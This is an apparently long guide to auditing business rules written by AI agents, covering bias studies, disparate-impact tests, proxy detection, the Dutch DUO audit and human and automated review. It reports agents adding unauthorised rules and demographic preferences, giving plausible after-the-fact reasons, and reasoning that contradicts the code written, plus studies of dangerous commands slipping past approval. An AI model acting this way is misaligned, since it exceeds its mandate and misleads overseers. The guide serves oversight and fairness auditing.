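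Models seem to show the least bias on the traits that get the most public attention. Du and colleagues had 11 models, up to GPT-4o, write scoring functions for job applicants, college applicants and patients. The functions showed less bias on race and gender than on age, income and parents' education. Every model gave extra points to college applicants whose parents had advanced degrees. This might be legal, but if a university had never decided to favour these applicants, the rule would be unauthorised.

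For occupations that mostly employ men, the GPT models added points for women, with the explanation that this promotes diversity. An employer that adopted such a rule would still be treating applicants differently because of sex, and the men it rejected might sue.

Du and colleagues also found more bias when models wrote test cases than when they wrote functions. The models often described a Black man when asked for a test case of a person at high risk of HIV. If an agent chooses its own test cases, some groups may hardly appear in them, so the auditor should set the traits of the people in the tests.

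### Telling a model to be fair

General instructions to be fair work badly. Rabbi and colleagues added a prompt that asked the models to think step by step and ensure fairness. The share of biased programs rose from 60.58% to 72.65% for GPT-3.5 and from 40.06% to 55.51% for codechat-bison, and fell slightly for CodeLlama. (The figures for Claude 3 Haiku are identical to those printed elsewhere in the paper for the model without the instruction, so they are probably a copying error.)

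The same thing happened with a team of agents, all running on GPT-3.5. One agent wrote the requirements, another designed the program, a third wrote the code and a fourth tested it. Without fairness instructions, 24.49% of the team's programs were biased. When the researchers told every agent to consider fairness and avoid social bias, 31.06% were biased.

Rabbi and colleagues suggest that the agents' responsibility for fairness became so diffuse that none took meaningful action. Their other results don't fit this explanation well, because bias was almost as common when a single agent had the responsibility. When only the programmer received the instruction, 30.54% of programs were biased, and when only the tester received it, 30.93% were.

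It seems more likely that the instruction led the model to think about race and sex and then write conditions about them, perhaps to help a disadvantaged group, as the GPT models did in the study by Du and colleagues. Such conditions count as bias in the paired-case test whichever group they favour. Some of the difference may also be chance, since each version of the team wrote one program per task and the comparison is between about 72 biased programs and 91.

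Naming the forbidden traits works much better. Bui and colleagues tried increasingly specific instructions on Llama 3.3 70B, in the machine-learning tasks.

| Instruction | Sensitive fields used |
|---|---|
| None | 89.1% |
| Avoid writing biased code | 85.7% |
| Do not use sensitive attributes | 57.1% |
| Do not use race, sex, age, foreign birth, city or region | 4.2% |

Weaker models followed the last instruction less reliably. CodeGemma 7B still used the sensitive fields 76.2% of the time.

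Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in lending. They had GPT-4o write functions that assess credit risk, and ran them on data about 1,000 people in Germany. When the prompt told the model to use every field, 62% of the functions were biased on sex. The share was 21% when the model could choose its fields, and zero when the prompt explained that sex is a protected attribute.

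Chen and colleagues count a function as biased only if changing a trait such as sex alters the decision for more than 10% of people. A function that changed the decision for 5% of people because of their sex would therefore count as unbiased. This threshold may be reasonable for comparing prompts, but it is too lenient for an audit, because a single refusal on grounds of sex can be unlawful.

Such instructions also depend on someone naming the right traits. For the lending task, Chen and colleagues treat only sex as protected. When GPT-4o could choose its fields, 94% of its functions gave different results for different ages, and US credit law restricts the use of age. One exception lets lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system that doesn't count an older applicant's age against them, but if-statements that a model wrote without analysing any repayment data probably wouldn't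 qualify.

### A separate reviewing agent

Rabbi and colleagues had more success with the Fairness Monitor Agent, a system of several agents. Before anyone writes code, one agent reads the task and sorts the inputs into those the decision needs and those it must not use. Anything the task doesn't clearly require goes on the forbidden list. The programmer receives this list and writes the code. A reviewing agent then compares the code with the list and reports each violation, and a repair agent rewrites the program, up to three times.

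The share of biased programs fell from 48.40% before the first repair to 27.99%, 21.87% and then 16.91%, a relative reduction of 65.1%. The researchers used GPT-3.5 for every role and ran the experiment once.

The baseline makes the reduction look larger than it might with a different one. The abstract describes the baseline as the result of a programmer working alone, but this programmer had already received the forbidden list. In another experiment in the same paper, a programmer who did work alone produced 35.95%. The reduction from that figure is 53%, which is still substantial. Giving GPT-3.5 the list appears to have done little by itself, and the repeated checking appears to have produced most of the benefit.

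The researchers' accuracy score for the programs also rose, from 75.80% to 83.97%. But leaving out sensitive fields raises this score, so the rise partly counts the same improvement twice. The score also depends only on which fields a program uses, so a program with an income limit of $30,000 would score as well as one with the correct limit of $3,000.

Almost all the remaining bias concerned employment status, which was still a factor in 16.62% of programs. Rabbi and colleagues write that the reviewer tends to accept employment status when it appears beside income, because the two are related in real life. They treat this as a failure, but the reviewer may sometimes be right to accept it in a benefits rule.

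The forbidden list would work well on the hardship plan if the agent drew up the list from the policy. It would permit income, debt, disability and earlier defaults but forbid postcode, so the reviewer would catch rule 5. But if the agent saw only a short request for "rules for a hardship plan", it would probably forbid disability too. The repair agent would then delete the exception promised in the policy.

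### Models that reason before writing code

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the code that nine small models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, wrote with and without reasoning on Du and colleagues' scoring tasks. On average, reasoning lowered the share of biased programs from 0.64 to 0.40, but it also lowered the code quality score from 0.72 to 0.59.

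The quality score comes from PyLint, a program that looks for likely errors and poor style in Python code. The score doesn't measure whether a rule makes the right decision. Sun and colleagues detected bias by analyzing the code automatically without running it, so a broken or unfinished program with no condition about race or sex would count as unbiased.

This may explain much of the improvement. The four models whose bias fell most were also the four whose quality fell most. For example, CodeLlama 7B's bias rate dropped from 0.78 to 0.21 while its quality score dropped from 0.47 to 0.14. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B went from 0.56 to 0.07 on bias and from 0.83 to 0.47 on quality. For the other five models, whose quality changed little or improved, the average bias rate fell only from 0.61 to 0.56. Reasoning may have made some models fairer and their code untidier, or their programs may have stopped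 working, but the study's results don't show which happened.

An auditor also shouldn't accept a model's reasoning as evidence about its rules. In one example, a model was writing a scoring function for a teacher-training program. Its reasoning included a warning not to disadvantage certain groups, but the function it wrote gave an extra point to applicants who were male or from a minority.

### Evidence on current models

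No one seems to have published a paired-case test of rules written by the leading models of late 2026. The newest widely used model in these experiments is probably GPT-5 Mini, one of the ten that Bui and colleagues tested. Their paper gives two sets of averages, apparently one with GPT-5 Mini and one without. If so, GPT-5 Mini used sensitive fields in about 64% of its if-statements, slightly more than the average for the other models.

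In more recent studies, models judge individual applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares how models screen the résumés of men and women. Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, had a gap of 5.80 percentage points, while GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, had no statistically significant gap. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), 18 models rated applicants for credit, jobs and rental housing. For jobs, 17 of the models favoured women and all 18 favoured Black applicants. The average differences were at most a few points out of 100, and some models showed the opposite pattern. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 gave Black applicants lower credit ratings than white applicants.

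These results suggest that an auditor shouldn't assume which group a model will favour. They don't show how often the same models would write such a preference into a rule. A model whose ratings favour women might still not write "add two points if female". If it did, a person reading the rules would be much more likely to notice the preference than if it appeared only in the ratings.

An organization can measure this for its own agent at little cost. It could give the agent the real policy and list of fields, ask it to write the same rule set 100 times, and count how often it uses a protected characteristic in a condition that isn't in the policy.

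### Permitted uses and the hardship plan

Some laws require software to use protected characteristics, as with the tax deduction for blind people and Medicaid's disability categories. The hardship plan's disability exception is similar. Here is how the agent's rules treat pairs of households with an income of $2,500 that differ only in whether a member is disabled:

| Debt | Earlier defaults | Not disabled | Disabled | Should the outcomes differ under the policy? |
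|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 0 | approve | approve | no |
| $700 | 0 | deny | approve | yes |
| $700 | 1 | deny | deny | yes |
| $700 | 2 | deny | deny | no |

A test that forbids every difference would flag the second row, where the rules are right, and pass the third, where they wrongly turn away a disabled household.

If the utility told its agent to remove all protected characteristics from the rules, the agent could delete rule 2, and disabled households with debts over $500 would lose the plan. Or it could delete only the words "a member is disabled" from rule 2, and the rules would then approve any household with an income under $3,000 and no earlier default, however much it owed. Both versions would pass the paired-case test for disability but break the policy.

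An auditor therefore needs a list of permitted uses. For each protected characteristic, the list should state what the rules may do with it, which passage of the policy requires this, and what legal authority allows it. The utility's entry for disability would allow the rules to waive the $500 debt limit for a household with a disabled member and fewer than two earlier defaults, and would cite the second and third parts of the policy and the relevant disability law. The list would allow no uses of race, sex or religion.

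Citing the policy passage isn't enough without the legal authority, because the policy itself may be illegal. If a lender's manual illegally demanded a longer work history from unmarried applicants, an agent could copy that demand into a rule and cite the exact page. Protected traits also differ by field, so a company that both hires people and lends money needs a separate list for each.

*Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) shows one possible way to organize such lists. It tests whether models reveal people's age, race or ethnicity when a task doesn't require it. Its tasks cover hiring, credit, housing, education, and health and insurance advice, and it lists the statutes relevant to each area. It doesn't establish whether any particular use is lawful, so a lawyer would still have to decide that for each entry.

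With the list, the auditor can test for the right differences. Changing a household's race must never change the outcome. Changing its disability status must change the outcome if the following condition holds, and must not change it otherwise:

I ≤ 3000 ∧ D > 500 ∧ k < 2

A solver could then find the household in the third row of the table, because the rules treat it the same whether or not a member is disabled. Whoever writes the entry should take the number of defaults from the policy, not from the agent's rules.

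The entry should also be narrow. An entry that permitted any use of disability would allow a rule that sends every disabled household to manual review, which would delay the households that the exception is meant to help.

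## Neutral rules that disadvantage protected groups

Rule 5 of the hardship plan sends approved households in listed postcodes to manual review. It mentions no protected characteristic, so it passes the paired-case test. The rule can still delay one group much more than another if the groups live in different places.

Suppose the utility approves 1,000 households, 400 from group X and 600 from group Y.

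| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Approved households | 400 | 600 |
| In listed postcodes | 240 | 90 |
| Avoid review | 160 (40%) | 510 (85%) |

Dividing 40% by 85% gives a selection-rate ratio of 0.47, so an approved household from group X is about half as likely as one from group Y to get the plan without a delay. Group X also faces review four times as often (60% against 15%). An auditor should report both figures, because one can look harmless when the other doesn't. If a shorter list sent only 4% of group X and 1% of group Y to review, the selection-rate ratio would be 0.97, but group X would still face review four times as often.

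### The four-fifths guideline

The best-known threshold for a selection-rate ratio is 0.8. *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (Thomas, 2009) traces it to a panel of 32 professionals that advised California's Fair Employment Practice Commission in 1971. Four federal agencies adopted it in their 1978 guidelines on hiring and promotion. Under those guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, another name for disparate impact (EEOC, 2024). Rule 5's ratio is far below 0.8, but the guidelines cover jobs, so the utility could use the threshold only as a rough benchmark.

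A ratio above 0.8 doesn't make a rule lawful. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and practically. For example, if a hiring rule accepted 98% of 10,000 men and 82% of 10,000 women, the ratio would be 0.84, but the rule would reject 1,600 more women than men, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

A ratio below 0.8 doesn't prove much when the groups are small. If 7 of 10 men and 5 of 10 women pass a test, the ratio is 0.71, and one more woman passing would raise it to 0.86. In *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) simulated groups that did not differ, and the ratio still often fell below 0.8.

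Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) write in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths guideline. They also criticize fairness software that has turned the guideline into a formula called "disparate impact". The formula divides the minority's rate by the majority's, whereas the guideline compares each group's rate with that of the group with the highest rate. If a rule disadvantages the majority, the software's ratio is above 1 and the software doesn't flag the rule.

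For rule 5, the gap of 45 percentage points is about 15 times its standard error, so an ordinary significance test, which assumes the households are independent, would rule out chance. But if the list has only four postcodes, the auditor has evidence about only four places, and next year's applicants from those places might be different.

The guideline may not last much longer. In June, the Justice Department issued an opinion against the 1978 guidelines, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026). The federal government's personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations on July 31 (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*). The EEOC projected in its agenda that it would rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January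 2027, according to the National Law Review. An auditor can still use the 0.8 threshold to decide which rules to look at first, since the arithmetic doesn't depend on the regulation.

### Finding proxies inside a rule set

An auditor can use a selection-rate ratio to detect that outcomes differ between groups, but not to identify which condition is responsible in a rule set with hundreds of them. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes how to find it by searching a program for parts that are both associated with a protected group and influential on the outcome.

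In rule 5, the part to examine is the condition "postcode is on the list". Let L be its answer for a household, yes or no, and let G be the household's group. The measure of association is:

d(L, G) = 1 − (H(L|G) + H(G|L)) ÷ H(L, G)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(L|G) is the remaining uncertainty about whether a household is on the list once the auditor knows its group, H(G|L) is the reverse, and H(L, G) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 0 if the list and the group are unrelated and 1 if each completely determines the other.

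To measure influence, the auditor picks two households at random, gives the first one the second one's answer to the condition, and leaves everything else about it unchanged. The influence is the probability that this swap changes the first household's outcome:

ι = Pr(outcome with own L ≠ outcome with the other household's L)

Among the 1,000 approved households, 33% are on the list, so the influence is 2 × 0.33 × 0.67, or about 0.44. The association is 1 − (0.754 + 0.810) ÷ 1.725, or about 0.09.

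The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Take each expression in the program, such as a single condition or a group of nested conditions. If it occurs several times, consider every combination of those places.
2. Calculate the expression's influence on the outcome.
3. Calculate its association with the protected group.
4. Report the expression if both figures reach thresholds that the auditor has chosen.

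Datta and colleagues prove that this finds every proxy that fits their definition, but the result depends heavily on the thresholds. Rule 5's association of 0.09 sounds negligible on a scale from 0 to 1, and an auditor who set the threshold at 0.1 would miss it. It would be better to decide first how large a disparity is worth investigating, then set the threshold at the association that disparity would produce.

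The association measure works in both directions so that it doesn't flag every rule that uses an address. A full postcode may predict a person's race quite well, but a bank that lends in one mostly white postcode and one mostly black one isn't using race, even indirectly. Being in one of those two postcodes is unrelated to race, so the algorithm doesn't flag that condition.

The method can also find proxies that a comparison of outcomes would miss. In another of the paper's examples, a bank lends to people in mostly white postcodes and also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and probably won't accept. The extra offers make the bank's decisions look unrelated to race. The algorithm still finds the postcode condition because it examines the parts of the program separately.

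*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), a companion paper, tested the method on models trained on four real datasets. The method found more proxies than removing the inputs associated with a protected trait did, and it also found violations that the researchers had planted. However, the algorithm doesn't look for combinations of many different expressions that can each have a weak influence but a strong one together. If an agent scattered the listed postcodes across thirty rules, mixed with other conditions, the algorithm might report none of them. An auditor of business rules can reduce this risk by collecting all the conditions that use the same input and testing them as one.

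### Checking a rule against a model of the population

An organization with thousands of old cases can run its rules on them and count the outcomes for each group. A new hardship plan has no old cases, but the organization could check the rules against a population model, a method proposed in *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016). The model is a small program that generates imaginary people whose characteristics occur with realistic probabilities. A government agency could publish such a model based on census data, though people who struggle with their energy bills may differ from the general population.

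*Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) tests a tool, FairSquare, that does this check automatically. The auditor supplies the rules, the population model and a limit, such as 0.8. FairSquare then tries to prove whether the following holds:

Pr(good outcome | group X) ÷ Pr(good outcome | group Y) > 0.8

It uses an SMT solver to find regions of possible inputs that lead to the same outcome, and adds up how likely each region is for each group. After each step it has a lower and an upper bound on the ratio. It stops when both bounds are on the same side of the limit.

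If the model for rule 5 places 60% of group X and 15% of group Y in listed postcodes, FairSquare would find the ratio of 0.47. If whoever wrote the model had assumed that address is unrelated to group, both groups in the model would have a 33% chance of living in a listed postcode. The ratio would be 1, and FairSquare would prove that the rule is fair.

In experiments with FairSquare, the results also depended on the population model. The tool solved 32 of 39 problems, proving 21 programs fair and 11 unfair. It found every program it could solve fair when the model treated people's traits as unrelated, but found many unfair when the model included realistic correlations, including several decision trees that never used a person's sex. On one of the unsolved problems, the tool had no answer after 15 minutes.

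A later tool, VeriFair, draws random people from the population model instead of adding up exact regions as FairSquare does. According to *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), VeriFair can give a wrong answer, unlike FairSquare, but its developers set the chance of error so low that it made practically no difference. Neither tool helps an auditor who doesn't know how the groups differ. More recent work has addressed that problem and the search for fairer alternatives.

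### The Dutch student-grant audit

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a short set of fixed rules to help its staff choose which students to investigate. Students who lived away from their parents could get a grant, and some claimed it while living at home. The rules gave each student a risk score from 0 to 180 based on their type of education, age and distance from their parents. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents scored higher. DUO considered a score of 60 or more high risk.

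In 2023, journalists contacted the lawyers of 376 students and reported that 367 of those students had a migration background, according to the first report by Algorithm Audit, which DUO hired to investigate. This was a good reason for an audit, but students who hire lawyers may not be typical of everyone DUO investigated.

DUO had no records of students' origins, but in May 2024 the national statistics office supplied totals for groups of students. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) used these totals to study 214,599 students from 2014. The rules put every student into one of 160 combinations of education, age and distance, and the statistics office counted how many students in each combination had a non-European background. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld those for groups of fewer than ten people.

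The researchers had a program sort the students into clusters without using any data on origin. It started with everyone in one cluster and repeatedly split the cluster in which the risk labels varied most. The researchers then tested the differences between clusters on students they had set aside. They estimated how many students in each cluster had a non-European background only after this test.

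| Cluster | Students | High risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| More students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The clusters mostly reproduce DUO's own criteria because the scores depended only on those criteria. Clustering could reveal such patterns in an opaque model, but here anyone who had read the rules already knew that vocational students living near their parents scored high. The new evidence was the statistics office's counts. An auditor of a decision table could skip the clustering and ask such an office who falls under each row.

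These figures also give a rough selection-rate ratio. If students of both backgrounds were equally likely to be labeled high risk within each cluster, about 28% of those with a non-European background got the label, compared with 18% of the others. That means 72% and 82% avoided it, a ratio of 0.88. This would pass the four-fifths guideline, though the true ratio is probably lower because background and score may also be related within a cluster. The Dutch government still apologized for indirect discrimination (the European term for disparate impact without sufficient justification) and announced €61 million in compensation.

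Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often than others even when their risk scores were low, so the rules were only part of the problem. An auditor who fixed the score but ignored how staff used it would have left that disparity in place. In October 2024, a Dutch court ruled that evidence from a discriminatory process of this kind was invalid, according to *DUO CUB*, a timeline of the case. An agency that uses a biased review rule can therefore also lose the cases the rule was meant to help it win.

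### Missing data, wrong guesses and interacting rules

Many organizations don't know which protected groups their customers belong to. Holstege and colleagues note that the GDPR restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion and health. The EU's AI Act makes an exception where such data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it is unclear how the two laws interact. Outside mortgage lending, American lenders generally lack data on applicants' race, according to *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022). The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to stop requiring employers to report the make-up of their workforces, which could leave outside auditors with less data.

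Auditors sometimes guess people's groups from their names and addresses. The evidence on DUO relied on surnames until the official counts arrived. Wrong guesses can hide a disparity. Suppose a program identifies the group correctly for 80% of the households in each group, and its mistakes are random. It would label 440 of the 1,000 approved households as group X, but 120 of those 440 would belong to group Y. The ratio for rule 5 would appear to be 0.67 instead of 0.47.

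Guesses based on addresses can have the opposite effect. In an extreme case, the program would label every household in a listed postcode as group X and every other household as group Y. Nobody labelled X would then avoid review and everybody labelled Y would, for a ratio of 0. An auditor testing a rule about postcodes should therefore avoid using postcodes to guess people's groups. A better check is to ask a sample of customers for their group, compare their answers with the guesses, and correct the estimate for the errors.

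Interactions between rules can also hide a disparity. Suppose all 400 applicants for the hardship plan from group X qualified, while 600 of the 1,275 from group Y did. Then 40% of the applicants in each group would get the plan without a review (160 of 400 and 510 of 1,275), and the overall ratio would be 1, but Rule 5 would still delay most of the approved households in group X. Under the EEOC's guidelines, agencies usually don't examine the separate steps of a hiring process if its overall result shows no adverse impact. That is an enforcement policy, though, and an auditor looking for bad rules should test each step as well as the overall result.

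DUO's criteria also interacted. Young students were less likely than older ones to have a non-European background, so a higher score for youth seems, on its own, to favour students with that background. But students with a non-European background were strongly overrepresented among 15- to 18-year-olds who lived within a kilometre of their parents. An auditor who tested age and distance separately would have missed this combined effect.

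### Looking for an alternative with less disparity

After finding a disparity, an auditor looks for another rule that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity. In US employment law, a plaintiff can win by identifying such a rule, even after the employer has justified its own. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that companies should have to do this search themselves. A learning program can usually produce many models that are about equally accurate but select different people, so a fairer one nearly always exists. Outsiders would have difficulty finding it.

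Some lenders already build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1–2% of the best, according to a few participants interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026). Participants also said that regulators had never specified how to measure disparity, and methods of searching for fairer models varied widely between companies.

The auditor can remove a condition from a business rule, move a threshold or replace an input, then run each version on the same cases. This requires a purpose that the auditor can measure. Suppose the utility's managers say that rule 5 is meant to catch false applications, and that 20 of the 1,000 approved applications are false.

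| Households sent to review | Number reviewed | False applications found | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in listed postcodes | 330 | 8 | 0.47 |
| A random selection | 330 | about 7 | about 1 |
| Those with no proof of income | 220 | 14 | 0.94 |

Checking households without proof of income is better in every respect, so the utility has no reason to keep the postcode list. Random selection is a harder case because it finds slightly fewer false applications (7 rather than 8). That difference could easily be chance, and a lender with a small tolerance for lost performance might accept it. The standard in the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion would be much harder for a plaintiff in an employment case to meet. The alternative must be equally effective and cost no more, and the employer wins if either point is reasonably debatable.

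An auditor who tries many versions of a rule should choose one using half the cases and test it on the other half. Otherwise the chosen version may look fair only because it happens to suit the people in the sample.

The search itself could also create legal risk. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Courts may not accept that argument, and it may not apply to a utility's customers, who aren't its employees. But an organization faces less risk if it can show that the new rule also serves its purpose better, as the check on proof of income does.

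The auditor can measure how well a rule serves a purpose but shouldn't decide whether the purpose justifies the disparity. Datta and colleagues leave that to a human expert. In an organization, the managers responsible for the policy should make this decision first, with legal advice, though a regulator or court may later disagree. US employers have to show business necessity, and European law requires a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary. DUO's distance criterion was consistently correlated with misuse of the grant, but that doesn't settle whether the criterion was necessary or whether another check would have worked as well.

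The AI agent shouldn't supply the purpose either. If a manager asks why it added the postcode list, it can give a plausible answer about fraud even if fraud wasn't the reason. The managers should look for a reason in documents written before the rule. If they find none, the utility can delete rule 5 as unauthorized without deciding whether a ratio of 0.47 is lawful.

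## Approving, recording and revising rules in use

If the utility's managers kept a provenance record for every rule, listing its source text, author, model, checks and approval, they could look up the reason for rule 5 in a minute. Without these records, they have to search old emails or ask the agent, which may by then run on a different model.

### What to record about each rule

These are invented records for two rules of the hardship plan.

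| | Rule 2 | Rule 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Approve if income is under $3,000, debt is over $500, a member is disabled and there is no earlier default | Send approved households in listed postcodes to manual review |
| Source passage | "A household loses that exception after two defaults on earlier plans" | None |
| Author | Setup agent, model version 7.2, March 3 | Setup agent, model version 7.2, March 3 |
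| Assumptions | "Debt" means unpaid utility bills only | These postcodes produce more false applications (no document supports this) |
| Checks passed | Logic check, assuming the first matching rule wins | Logic check, paired-case test for race |
| Approver | Billing manager, March 10 | Billing manager, March 10, as part of the whole rule set |
| In force | From April 1 | From April 1 |

Rule 5 passed its checks, and a manager approved the rule set that contained it. An auditor can spot the problem because the rule has no source passage, and can find such gaps among hundreds of rules by filtering a spreadsheet. Rule 2 has a source passage, but the passage allows one default and the rule allows none. Anyone can see this mistake by comparing the two cells.

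An agent that has to fill in the source field might cite an irrelevant passage, such as the policy's sentence about income to support rule 5. The field should therefore contain the policy's exact words, so that a program can confirm they appear in the policy and a person can judge whether they support the rule.

The utility can use the dates to find which households a faulty rule may have affected, as long as it also stores the rule set version with each decision. The model version matters most if a model still extracts facts from documents after the rules go live, because a model can change while its name stays the same.

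### From draft to repayment

A rule goes through several stages, and the agent should control only the first.

| Stage | What happens with the hardship plan |
|---|---|
| Draft | The agent writes the rules and a record for each |
| Independent check | Someone else works out test cases from the policy, and a solver looks for gaps and conflicts |
| Approval | The manager responsible for the policy accepts or rejects each rule |
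| Trial | The rules run on new applications, but clerks still make the decisions |
| Release | The rules start to decide applications |
| Monitoring | Staff check samples of both approvals and refusals |
| Correction | A changed rule goes back through the check, approval and trial |
| Repayment | The utility finds the households that a wrong rule harmed and compensates them |

Approval seems the strongest safeguard because a person with authority reads the rule, though recent experiments suggest that readers miss many errors even in work they didn't write. The developers in the bankruptcy experiment mostly missed their own errors, which is still a good reason to have someone else read the rule.

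### How well people spot a wrong rule

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether short conditions written by AI models correctly described what small functions do. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct conditions but only 49% of the wrong ones, which is about as good as chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

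In the worst example, a function returned the items that two lists have in common. About 92% of the programmers shown a correct condition for this function accepted it, but only 10% of those shown a wrong one noticed the error. More experienced programmers did no better overall.

Explanations in plain English didn't help either. Programmers were more confident with an explanation that left out part of the condition than with no explanation (4.25 against 3.99), and they judged less accurately than with a complete one. An agent's summary of rule 2 as "approves disabled households with high debts" would be incomplete in this way.

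These conditions are short and logical, like business rules, but half of them were wrong, whereas most rules in a real set are probably right. A manager may also know the hardship policy better than the programmers knew an unfamiliar function. If the percentages did carry over to a set of 200 rules with 10 errors, the reviewer would catch about 5 of the errors but also reject about 49 correct rules, and the agent's owner would soon learn to ignore rejections.

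Many approvers can't read code. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave ten marketing and sales professionals accurate descriptions of data analyses done by an AI model. Every task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus. The participants still missed serious flaws, especially omissions.

In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed the mistake. In a second survey, eight of nine noticed it when the description listed the AI's steps separately, but only four of nine did when the description also offered technical alternatives for each step. The groups were very small, but the result suggests that a manager would benefit more from a clear list of conditions than from a long discussion of other ways to write them.

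A list of conditions still doesn't reveal a missing one, so the approver should also see the rules' decisions for a few of the test households. A manager could then disagree with, for example, a decision to refuse a household that has a disabled member, owes $700 and has defaulted once.

### Approval fatigue

People also become less careful when they have to approve many requests. The best evidence comes from coding agents that ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

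The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. But its data from ordinary use fit the same pattern. Users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. Part of that gap must be because most commands are harmless and plans are often a matter of taste. Still, it suggests that an organization should ask managers a few questions about what a rule set will do, instead of asking them for 200 separate approvals.

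Letting people set their own rules in advance may not solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who approved an agent's actions one at a time with people who first wrote rules about what it could do. It reports that people who approved actions individually allowed 40% of those that went beyond the task. In the initial sample of 94 people, the written rules blocked 25 percentage points less of this overreach than individual approvals did. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

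*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists several remedies, such as moving reviewers between tasks, having them regularly do the work without AI, and auditing past approvals. It also recommends that reviewers not benefit from what they approve. At the utility, this would rule out a manager whose bonus depends on launching the new system by April. The utility could also test its reviewers the way Anthropic did, by occasionally including a rule it knows is wrong and counting how many reviewers reject it.

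### Automated reviewers

In Anthropic's study, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline over a long session. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the check would have blocked in that study. Also, deleting a database is dangerous under almost any policy, whereas a rule with one default instead of two is wrong only under this policy.

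Evidence from code review is more directly relevant. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers code changes that had introduced bugs developers later found and fixed. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its five most important comments. The best result from a model released five months earlier was 47.7%. Opus 5 also found 64.2% of the bugs that had passed the original review and were discovered only after the change became part of the software.

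Performance fell by up to 25.5% on private code from a large company, partly because more of the bugs in that code required knowledge of the wider project. The AI reviewers also sometimes accepted misleading code comments as accurate. If the agent had written the comment "households lose the exception after any default" above rule 2, an AI reviewer might well have treated it as the policy.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tried a harder test with newer models. They selected 90 code changes that had passed an ordinary set of tests, but 55 of the changes were wrong by a stricter standard. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each change at three levels of effort. Every combination of model and effort level accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes. More effort reduced that share, from 67% to 45% for Claude Opus 5.5.

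The reviewers wrongly rejected correct changes in only 27 of 315 reviews. They were also cheap, at about 9 cents per review for Opus. This is a good reason to use an automated reviewer as an extra check, but not to let it approve rules alone. Shen and colleagues also found that for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the written request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. In those cases, the reviewer may have read the request reasonably, and the request or the test may be at fault.

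The documents a reviewer is given probably matter more than how hard it tries. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, planted errors in short programs and asked AI models to review them without the rules the programs were meant to follow. In one experiment, all four models missed a violation of a medical coding rule in all five attempts. Another program swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude defended the swapped figures as the official rule every time, while Google's Gemini caught the error every time.

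Tests written from the rules caught every error, but Zietsman knew where the errors were when he prepared the tests. In an early run of his study, the programs' descriptions happened to state the correct rules, and he had to remove them because the models were just comparing the code with the description. An auditor, however, should want that comparison. A reviewer that sees only the five hardship rules cannot know that the policy allows one default, so it should also receive the policy, but not the agent's explanation of it.

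### Trying the rules without effect

After approval, the utility can run the new rules alongside its clerks before the rules decide anything. Amazon's AgentCore, which checks AI agents' actions against written rules, has a setting for this. According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, LOG_ONLY mode records what the rules would have decided without enforcing it, while ENFORCE mode allows or blocks the action.

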